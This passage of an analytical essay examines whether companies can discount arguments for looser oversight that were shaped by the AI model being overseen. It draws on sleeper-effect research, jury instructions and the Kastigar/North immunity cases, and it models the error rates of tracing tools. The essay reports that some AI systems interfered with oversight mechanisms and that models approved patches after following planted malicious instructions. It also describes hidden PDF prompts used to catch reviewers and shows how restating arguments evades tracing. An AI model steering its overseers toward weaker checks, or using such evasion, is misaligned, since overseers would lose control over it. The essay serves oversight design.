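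Other experiments have found larger penalties. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message may not match how much it changes their views. Similarly, a manager could sincerely say she thinks less of the memo now and still approve sampling.

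### The sleeper effect

A reader who discounts a message may later stop discounting it. During the Second World War, psychologists led by Carl Hovland showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film's effect was larger after nine weeks. Hovland's group called this delayed increase the sleeper effect, and suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source and later forgotten the source. The term now refers to a message gaining influence after people lose track of why they distrusted it.

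*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. In each, people read or heard a persuasive message along with a "discounting cue", such as an untrustworthy source or a note saying the message was false. Researchers measured their opinions soon afterwards and again later, typically after two or three weeks. The table gives the average change between the two measurements in standard deviations. A positive figure means people moved towards the message's position.

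| Group | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | −0.21 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| Message with any discounting cue | +0.08 |
| Cue was an untrustworthy source | +0.02 |
| Cue was a disclaimer | +0.22 |
| Cue came after the message, and readers were able and motivated to think about it | +0.25 |

On average, distrusted messages did not gain influence, because people who had seen no message changed their views just as much. The gap between distrusted and trusted messages narrowed because trusted messages lost influence. Distrusted messages gained influence mainly under the conditions in the last row. People who think carefully about an argument remember it, and a later warning can suppress its effect for a while without changing what they remember.

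The manager fits those conditions fairly well. She knows the subject, the decision matters to her, and she read the memo before anyone traced its origin. But the warning she receives is about a source, and source warnings produced much smaller effects. Even when people learned after the message that its source was untrustworthy, the increase was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Disclaimers always followed the message in these experiments, so timing may partly explain their larger effect. The manager's rebound could range from negligible to about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be up to 5 percentage points if managers' estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points.

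People also discounted the messages only partly at first. Immediately after a message with a discounting cue, they were 0.19 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had seen no message.

Forgetting is probably only part of the explanation. In early experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source when researchers asked, so Hovland and a colleague proposed that they had only stopped associating the source with the message. The manager might likewise know that the model suggested sampling, yet not think of that when someone mentions the backlog. In 11 of the data sets, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the cue. Failing to think of the source is different from the error in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, where people misremembered which ideas came from a chatbot, but each could make the other worse.

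If people still remember the source but no longer connect it with the message, a reminder should help. In a 1953 experiment included in the meta-analysis, people reminded of the untrustworthy source just before the second measurement moved away from the message by 0.21 standard deviations, while people without the reminder moved towards it by 0.11. Each group was small enough that its change could have been chance, so this is only suggestive. The company could easily put a note about the model's part at the top of the memo and have the manager reread it on the day she decides, whereas participants in these experiments usually had to rely on memory.

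The sleeper effect has a history of failed replications. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called it notoriously difficult to obtain, then produced it reliably across a long series of experiments by controlling conditions such as whether people noted the important arguments. The studies in the meta-analysis were mostly of students, with a median of only 27 people receiving a discounting cue. Later work has broadly supported the idea that the effect depends on what people attend to. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2016) found the usual effect when people had concentrated on the arguments. It also found a reverse version, in which a weak message from a credible source became more persuasive with time. A poor memo by a respected engineer might likewise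 become more persuasive if colleagues remember that she recommended sampling but not why. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) reports that warnings on fake news helped only briefly.

### Jurors told to disregard evidence

When a witness mentions evidence that the rules exclude, judges regularly tell jurors to disregard it entirely, which is harder than discounting it. Researchers test these instructions on mock jurors by keeping the rest of the case the same. Gizmodo's *Experiments Show That a Jury Cannot Disregard Testimony* describes one experiment in which people read the transcript of a murder trial where the judge ruled a wiretap inadmissible.

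*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Courts still depend on such instructions. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeals courts repeatedly hold that the instructions protect defendants' rights well enough.

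The reason for excluding evidence affects whether jurors disregard it. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, who found that jurors complied when a judge excluded evidence as not credible, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. A confession that the police recorded without a warrant is still a confession, so a juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a reason to use it.

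The manager could react to a discounting rule in the same way. "Company policy gives less weight to arguments from the model" sounds like a technicality, especially to someone who has found the argument convincing. She would have a better reason to adjust if someone could truthfully explain that this model would probably have written an equally convincing memo had sampling been dangerous. She could also use that explanation to judge roughly how far to adjust.

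People can also adjust too far. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, an article summarised by the US Justice Department's research library, notes that an order to disregard evidence can increase its influence, but jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore it that they favour the defendant. With the earlier figures, a manager who learns that the memo came from the advocate should end at 33%. If she ends at 20%, below the 30% she started with, she has treated a convincing case for sampling as evidence against it. That would make sense only if the model were more likely to produce a convincing case when sampling was unsafe than when it was safe.

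Jurors' difficulties do not apply directly to her. They must give the evidence no weight, while she has to give it some, and it is unclear which is easier. They also decide once, on the evidence that lawyers present. She can postpone the decision, or try sampling on low-risk files and reverse the change if something goes wrong. She can also pass the decision to a colleague who has not read the memo, whereas a judge who wanted jurors who had not heard the excluded evidence would have to declare a mistrial and start again.

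### Testimony that prosecutors may not use

American law on compelled testimony is stricter, because it does not depend on anyone's ability to disregard what they have heard. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. But the government can compel them to testify if it grants "use immunity", a promise not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, to prosecute them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement on the condition that prosecutors prove their evidence came from a source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony". A company could similarly require whoever proposes looser oversight to show that the case for it is independent of the model.

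Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, doubted that prosecutors could honestly offer such proof. He wrote that information takes long and winding paths through an investigative bureaucracy, and that even a prosecutor acting in good faith could not be certain that none of several hundred employees had used the testimony. A company whose staff talk to the model every day has the same problem.

A prosecution tested the rule 15 years later. Oliver North, a White House aide, had helped run secret arms sales to Iran, and some of the proceeds went to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 Congress gave him immunity and questioned him for six days on live television. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel on the case, had expected this. His staff avoided the broadcasts and sealed records of what they already knew, which lawyers called "canning" the evidence. They avoided the coverage so thoroughly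 that they missed the televised admission by John Poindexter, North's former superior, that he had destroyed a key presidential document. They learned of it only when North described the destruction at his trial.

A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the convictions aside in *United States v. North* (1990). The court accepted that the prosecutors had avoided North's testimony to Congress, but it described many of the witnesses as "thoroughly soaked" in it. Officials had watched North on television, annotated transcripts and used them to prepare colleagues to testify. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had testified to Congress before North did. After hearing North, he asked to testify again, revised his account and remembered things he had not mentioned the first time. He later became an important prosecution witness.

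The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, had considered this acceptable as long as the witnesses told the truth. He reasoned that nobody could determine whether their memories would have been substantially different without North's testimony, except perhaps by holding a trial before the trial. The same difficulty prevents anyone from running the counterfactual test on a single memo. The appeals court agreed that the problem was probably insoluble in some cases, but concluded that if prosecutors could not separate a witness's own memory from what North had said, they might have to give up the case. The judges imagined a witness who has forgotten an event, listens to the defendant's compelled testimony from the public gallery and then "remembers" the event in court. The government has used the testimony even if everything the witness says is true.

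Prosecutors and the judge had also told witnesses to say only what they personally knew, but the court thought witnesses could not filter every answer that way. It ordered a hearing that would go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Prosecutors had to show that each witness had more likely than not made no use of North's testimony. They could do this by proving that the witness had never encountered it, or that the evidence matched something they had put on record before the witness did. On rehearing, the D.C. Circuit rejected Walsh's argument that evidence gathered by untainted prosecutors must itself be untainted. Likewise, a quarantined group can gather tainted evidence if it interviews reviewers who have discussed sampling with the model.

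According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, Walsh concluded that meeting the court's requirements would be very difficult and enormously burdensome. *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993), which reproduces the summary of his final report, dates the dismissal of the prosecution to 16 September 1991, after hearings had begun. His estimate seems fair, since a hearing of the same kind in another case in 2009 lasted three weeks and involved 25 witnesses, including the entire prosecution team.

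In *United States v. Poindexter*, the same appeals court went further: according to the Office of Independent Counsel, prosecutors now had to show that the compelled testimony had not influenced witnesses' thinking, even in ways the witnesses were not conscious of. North, called as a witness against Poindexter, had said he could no longer tell what he had experienced from what he had heard Poindexter say. The trial judge decided that North was lying to help a former colleague and let him testify. The appeals court ruled that even if North had lied, prosecutors had not proved that his memory was unaffected by Poindexter's testimony, and it reversed all of Poindexter's convictions. Chief Judge Abner Mikva, dissenting in part, complained that "a well timed case of amnesia" could now get a potential witness out of testifying.

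Together these rulings suggest that it is nearly impossible for people to prove by their own account that they weren't influenced, because they may not know what influenced them and others can't safely rely on their word. The North court instead accepted external proof, either from a witness who was never exposed or from a record made before the exposure. The engineer can't offer such a witness, but she might have some earlier records, and her manager could check the memo against them item by item, as the court did. If a ticket from March already gives the size of the backlog, that part of the memo is independent of the afternoon's conversation. If the proposal to review one in ten changes appears nowhere before that afternoon, the manager should assume that the model may have shaped it.

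The engineer's own word would not be enough under this standard, even if she correctly remembered that the idea was hers. The court asked whether exposure had shaped the testimony at all, which is a broader question than who thought of something first. She could hardly show that an afternoon of discussion had not influenced her.

A rule this strict is also open to abuse. The appeals court accepted that the rule would apply even if officials had deliberately immersed themselves in North's testimony to derail the prosecution. In a company, a colleague who opposed sampling could email the model's argument to the whole department, and nobody there could then show that they had proposed sampling independently of the model. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's case, thought the majority had turned a limited immunity into a sweeping one. She also noted that North's lawyers had not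 identified any tainted testimony.

The courts were strict because they were protecting a constitutional right, a reason a company lacks. They asked whether the government had used the testimony and treated its truth as irrelevant. The manager cares about the model's influence only because it bears on whether sampling is safe, so she can accept a tainted proposal if enough of the evidence for it holds up independently. She can also have people plant new faults or recount last year's harmful changes, which would produce evidence that did not exist when the engineer wrote the memo. Walsh could not similarly replace witnesses to the events of 1985 with ones who had never heard North speak.

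## Whether a discounting rule can be enforced

Before a manager can discount an argument, someone has to decide that the rule covers it. The rule therefore has to define when an argument counts as shaped by the overseen model, and set out how to detect this, who must prove what, and what happens when the rule applies. No company is known to have adopted such a rule for arguments about oversight. In the nearest working example, a conference punished reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to.

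### A source rule that organisers enforced

ICML, a large machine learning conference, ran its 2026 peer review under two policies. One let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews. The other banned AI entirely and applied only to reviewers who had accepted the ban. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how they caught reviewers who broke it. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer working without AI would almost never use both by chance. A person also checked every match.

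The organisers found that 506 reviewers had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. All four parts of enforcement were in place. Any use of AI counted as a violation, the hidden phrases detected it, the organisers had to prove each case, and reviewers had agreed to the ban beforehand.

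Agarwal and colleagues concede that the hidden-prompt method was easy to get around, and that it may have caught only people who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer. The Transmitter quotes one researcher, Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. It also quotes Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and calls them "viable and feasible". Hidden prompts are viable for catching copied text, but the engineer, who was allowed to use the model, copied nothing. A phrase planted in the model's answers would not have appeared in the memo she wrote the next morning.

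The definition, "materially different without the model," is sensible, but it would also cause trouble because authors have to apply it to themselves. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how honest scholars come to under-report AI help. Phrases like "substantial AI assistance" have no clear boundary. Authors play down early exploration with a model because they rewrote everything later. They also compare themselves with someone who accepted whatever the model produced, when the relevant comparison is with someone who worked alone. Others write a statement so vague that it is true regardless. Loi infers these mechanisms and does not measure them, but the engineer could do any of these things without lying.

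A company could avoid some of this by tying the rule to a checkable event, such as a person discussing code review with the overseen model in the three months before proposing a change to the review process. The rule would then depend on direct exposure instead of influence, so it would also apply to people whose minds the model never changed.

### What a "clean" label is worth

In the earlier example, the manager initially put the chance that sampling was safe at 30%. A convincing memo raised this to 63% if an ordinary author wrote it and to 33% if a skilled advocate did. Those figures apply only if she knows which kind of author wrote it. In practice she would rely on a tracer, meaning whatever logs, questions and detectors the company uses, and it would make mistakes.

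Let m be the share of attempted arguments that are model-shaped, c the share of those that the tracer catches, and f the share of other arguments that it flags by mistake. Among the arguments it labels clean, the share that are actually model-shaped is

s = m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − f)].

If 60% of attempts are model-shaped and the tracer catches half of them with 5% false alarms, then s, the model-shaped share of arguments that pass as clean, is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38), or 44%. The chance that a clean argument would convince the manager if sampling were unsafe is the weighted average of the two authors' chances, 0.44 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.2, or about 0.42. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.9, and a convincing "clean" memo supports an estimate of 45% instead of 63%.

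| Model-shaped share of attempts | Clean labels that are wrong | Estimate with no tracer | Estimate after "clean" | Estimate after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 16% | 51% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 44% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
| 95% | 91% | 34% | 34% | 33% |

The tracer is nearly useless in the last row because almost every argument there is model-shaped, so the few that are not make up a small part of those it labels clean. To raise the estimate after a clean label to 60%, the tracer would have to catch about 96% of model-shaped arguments in the middle row and 99.7% in the last.

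The label is also less reliable for the arguments that matter most, which are the ones that convince the manager. The 44% figure covers every attempt, including weak ones she would reject anyway. Skilled advocates convince her more often, so about 60% of the convincing arguments labeled clean are model-shaped.

These results assume that neither the decision to attempt an argument nor the model's involvement in it depends on whether sampling is safe. If people turn to the model mainly when they can't make a case unaided, its involvement is evidence against the argument, and the table is too generous. The results also assume that, for a given source, the tracer's mistakes don't depend on whether the argument is convincing or its conclusion true. This second assumption could easily fail, because an author who carefully reworks the model's case may make it both more persuasive and harder to trace.

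The right row is uncertain. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that by September 2026 Claude was involved in some capacity in 90% of Anthropic's research and development and "led" 26% of it, meaning that it took a task from a general instruction to a finished result that a person mainly reviews. Neither number measures how often the model shapes an argument about oversight. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) offers another clue, from the compulsory AI-use statements of 160 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. One statement mentioned AI only as part of the paper's method. Of the other 159, 61 reported at most help with text and similar chores, and 37 reported at most help with code. The remaining 61, or 38%, reported help with ideas, analysis or other research, and in 24 of these AI had done research work largely on its own.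 None of the statements reported using no AI. If some authors understated the help they received, the true share would be higher than 38%.

### Incentives to conceal

An author who admits AI help loses trust even where no rule discounts her work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, summarise 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had relied on AI. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), the paper behind that summary, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, so an author does better to disclose it only if she expects to be found out.

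A discounting rule would widen that gap. With the invented figures, the manager's estimate goes to 33% if the engineer discloses the model's part, and to 45% if she says nothing and gets a clean label. A manager whose threshold for trying sampling is 40% would therefore reject the proposal if she disclosed. Loi expects the pressure to grow with the importance of the work, so readers would learn least about the most important arguments.

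A penalty for concealment could offset this, but it may have to be large. Call the value of approval to the author V. If the manager refuses every proposal that an author discloses as model-shaped or the tracer flags, concealing pays unless the penalty for being caught is at least

V(1 − c) / c.

The penalty has to be V when the tracer catches half of model-shaped arguments, and 9V when it catches a tenth. If the tracer also wrongly flags 5% of unaided authors, the 9V penalty means that each unaided author loses 0.45V on average. An advocate can push the catch rate down towards a tenth by restating the model's argument in her own words. At that rate, a clean label in the 60% example supports an estimate of 41%, the same as having no tracer.

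Safe harbours would let a company deter concealment with a smaller penalty. A safe harbour is a promise that people who meet some condition, here disclosure, won't suffer a particular penalty. A company could promise that disclosure would never affect an engineer's own evaluation, and that any disclosed proposal would get a fair test at the company's expense. If a share d of disclosed proposals still win approval, the penalty needed to deter concealment falls to V(1 − c − d) / c. With c and d both at one half, the company needs no penalty. The promise protects the author but still lets the manager discount the argument.

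ICLR already rejects papers that fail to disclose extensive AI use, and it uses detectors only to pick out papers for senior reviewers to examine. The review memo should require disclosure of contact with the model, because a penalty for misreporting whose idea it was would punish the ordinary forgetting seen in the memory experiment. An engineer who falsely denies having discussed code review with the model at all can less plausibly blame a bad memory.

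Requiring disclosure without checking it achieves little. About 70% of the journals examined in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* had a policy on AI, and most of those required disclosure. But when the researchers searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, they found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing in the methods or acknowledgements. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. The search would have missed disclosures placed elsewhere, and the disclosure rate was rising, though only to 0.43%. Schilke and Reimann think the threat of exposure can make people comply, provided someone enforces the policy strictly.

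Automatic records reduce the reliance on confession because the author doesn't choose whether to create them, but they can be incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed agents' calls to other agents entirely. A company that required logged tools for any work on oversight proposals could treat a missing log as a breach in itself, which is easier to prove than a model's influence on the proposal.

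### Four rules applied to the review memo

A company could assign the burden of proof in several ways. The table applies four possible rules, none of which is an established policy, to the engineer's memo.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Likely errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount only proven model arguments | The company must show that the model shaped the memo | Misses restated ideas and unlogged conversations | Low: a search and some reading |
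| Presume model influence unless disproved | The engineer must show that her case is independent | Discounts many unaided arguments | High for authors, who need dated records |
| Demand more evidence for every loosening | The engineer must show that sampling is safe, whoever thought of it | Rejects or delays sound proposals that are hard to test | High for the company on every proposal |
| Discount by degree of exposure | The company must show how much contact she had with the model on the subject | Mistakes contact for influence, and misses contact through colleagues | Moderate: logs, questions and a judgement |

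Enforcing the first rule depends on whether the company kept the log of the engineer's afternoon. An investigator can use the log to see who raised sampling first, but if it is gone, the memo gets full weight. In the 60% example, out of every 100 attempted arguments, 30 model-shaped ones would not be discounted and 2 unaided ones would be. The rule is fair to authors, but the manager would be wrong to treat each clean argument as worth 63%.

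The second rule reverses the burden of proof, as American courts did for prosecutors in the *Kastigar* and *North* cases. The engineer's argument would be discounted because she couldn't rule out the influence of that afternoon. Suppose half of the unaided authors could prove their independence and one in twenty of the others were wrongly judged independent. In every 100 attempts, the rule would then let through 3 model-shaped arguments and discount 20 unaided ones. If nearly everyone uses the model, as the ICLR statements suggest, few people could prove their independence. The rule would then discount nearly every proposal for looser oversight, and the people making them wouldn't know what further evidence would earn approval.

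Requiring more evidence from everyone solves that last problem, and no one can evade the requirement by rewording the memo. The engineer would have to test the arrangement, for example by having people plant faults among the changes or by running a trial on low-risk files. Suppose a safe arrangement passes the test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 15%, a likelihood ratio of 6. If the result is independent of the memo, one pass raises the manager's confidence that the arrangement is safe from 63% to 91% when an ordinary author wrote the memo, and from 33% to 75% when the advocate did. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise her confidence to 98% and 95%. The gap between the two cases would shrink from 30 points to 4, so the company would have much less reason to trace the memo.

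The tests then have to be independent of the model, because a model that wrote the planted faults or counted the results would again be influencing the argument. Outside reviewers can help, since they can examine an argument without knowing which sentences a model drafted. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and expected the company to revise the public version of its report as a result. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in how the country regulates AI. Every proposal would need this checking, though, including a trivial one from someone who has never used the model. A company could limit the work by requiring less evidence when a change is small and easy to reverse.

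Discounting by degree avoids an all-or-nothing verdict. The manager could adjust the chance that an author would make a convincing case for an unsafe change according to how much contact the author had with the model. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones:

| Exposure | Chance of a convincing case if sampling is unsafe | Manager's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None on this subject | 0.2 | 63% |
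| Heard the model's idea from a colleague | 0.3 | 53% |
| Discussed the subject with the model | 0.5 | 41% |
| Submitted the model's own case | 0.7 | 33% |

The engineer falls in the third row. She gains less by hiding her conversation than she would if disclosing it put her in the last row, and nobody has to establish whose idea sampling was. However, the middle figures are guesses. Long contact with the model may also mean that she spent the afternoon attacking its proposal, which should count in her favour.

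Existing ideas about grading AI help don't supply better figures. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) identifies four factors that authors could describe: how replaceable the AI was, how much effort they put in, how intentional their use was, and how directly they incorporated its output. The engineer worked hard and incorporated no text, so on two of the four factors her memo would appear barely influenced by AI. The factors help readers judge how much of the writing is the author's, but they are a poor guide to whether a model chose the conclusion.

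AI reviewers, at least, can distinguish between degrees of AI use. Leysen and colleagues gave six of them the same papers and changed only the statement about AI use. In the combinations tested, no reviewer rated papers significantly lower for AI help with writing, code or research than for no AI use. All six gave lower ratings when AI was credited with everything, and three did so when an agent was credited with planning and running the experiments. In a simulation where one AI reviewer decided alone, the significant penalties for disclosing agent use raised the share of accepted papers that were then rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points above the share a second review alone would have rejected. The researchers used a single wording for each level of AI use, so the reviewers may have been reacting to the phrasing. Authors who expect a penalty for agent use still have a reason to describe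 an agent as an assistant.

### Objections to discounting by source

A discount will sometimes suppress true arguments, and whether that matters depends on the decision. If sampling is safe, it saves the company 300 hours of review a month, as in the earlier example. If it is unsafe, suppose the company loses H hours a month more than it saves. The manager should approve sampling when the odds that it is safe, multiplied by 300, exceed H. After a memo from an ordinary author, she should approve if H is below about 514, and after one from the advocate, if H is below about 147. The source therefore changes her decision only when H is between those figures. She should approve sampling below that range and refuse it above, regardless of the model's part in the memo, so working this out first could save the company a search through its engineer's conversations.

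When the source does matter, the manager can discount an argument without rejecting it by asking for a test or a blind re-derivation. A true argument has a good chance of passing either. The drawback is delay, which loses 300 hours for each month that a safe change has to wait.

Another objection is that the model may only be repeating what people wrote. Inspecting a sample instead of every item is an old practice in manufacturing, and any large model has probably read about it. If the engineer could have found sampling in a textbook, it seems odd to discount it because she found it in a conversation. The objection succeeds for the general idea, since she can cite the textbook and the manager can read it. But nobody wrote in advance that sampling suits this model's code. The model can also select which arguments to present, even if people wrote all of them. If it has read ten arguments for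 sampling and ten against, it can act like the clever arguer with the box and present only the ten in favor.

A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that the company's commercial interest may distort the argument more than the model does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. A manager in that position has a motive to approve sampling before any model argues for it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* likewise predicts that people who distrust their AI will move more slowly and lose out to competitors who don't.

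With the invented figures, if deadline pressure raises an ordinary author's chance of producing a convincing case for unsafe sampling from 0.2 to 0.5, a memo written without any model supports an estimate of 41%, not 63%. Bringing in the advocate lowers the estimate only to 33%, so commercial pressure accounts for 22 points of the 30-point drop. The model's involvement still matters, because an engineer under pressure is likely to ask it for the case she already wants, and an obliging model will supply one. But the example suggests that a rule aimed only at the model would leave the larger bias in place, and that someone with no stake in the backlog should apply the rule.

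Pressure can also loosen oversight without anyone making an argument that could be discounted. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies methods from safety engineering to companies' internal coding agents. In one of its scenarios, permission exceptions gradually accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and the number of changes grows while the number of reviewers doesn't, so each change gets less attention. In another, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, then checks whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. The analysis relies on public documents, so it identifies ways oversight could weaken but doesn't establish that it has weakened at any company. Catching this kind of drift would take regular measurements of review quality, which a discounting rule doesn't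 provide.

A rule that covers only arguments for looser oversight would also miss a model that misled its overseers by arguing for more of the wrong checks, such as having people read every line of harmless code until they are too tired to notice problems. Many proposals also tighten one kind of oversight while loosening another, such as a plan to have an AI monitor examine every change while people read a tenth of them.

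There is a decent case for treating a model's arguments for looser oversight more sceptically than its arguments for tighter oversight. Unnecessary review wastes time, while a harmful change that nobody reads may be hard to undo, and a model arguing for its own freedom has no obvious motive to ask for more supervision. Existing rules may also favour expansion. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that published company frameworks specify who can expand a model's deployment but not who can cut it back. But models can also influence arguments for tighter oversight. The researchers on that paper had language models suggest candidate failures and drift patterns, reviewed the output themselves, and warned that this help could skew which scenarios they considered. Because the paper recommends more scrutiny, a one-sided rule would never prompt anyone to check what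 the models had left out. A better rule would require checking the source of arguments for either looser or tighter oversight, and would require more proof where a mistake would do more damage.

The overseen model may also build or run the tracing tools. This worry is realistic because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that in an October 2026 securities filing, the company described incidents in which AI systems, including its own, tried to interfere with mechanisms for evaluating or overseeing models. According to the article, systems assigned to assess other models had also misbehaved.

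Even without such intentions, a model can judge its own work poorly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes in the one where the model had produced them. Models often rated the same work as safer or more correct in the second case. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated a working patch above a faulty one fell from 99% to 89% when it judged its own patch in the same response. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch in which they had followed a planted malicious instruction. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the conversation. The study used no models newer than 2025 and did not test whether models can trace where an argument came from.

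Those results suggest asking the model about its influence only in a fresh session, never in the conversation under investigation. This reduces accidental leniency but would not stop a model from deliberately hiding its part. To guard against that, the company needs tools that the model can't alter, such as a plain word search of the logs run by an outside evaluator. More AI checkers help only up to a point. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows one operator on one platform, extra AI reviewers and monitors proved useful, but the operator could not assume their output was true.

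People can also test the tracer by planting memos whose history they know, some written after a long conversation with the model and some without it. About 96 memos of the first kind would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. Staff would have to write the memos as carefully as a real advocate would, because a tracer that catches lazy copying may still miss an engineer who thought the model's idea over for a night and wrote it up alone.
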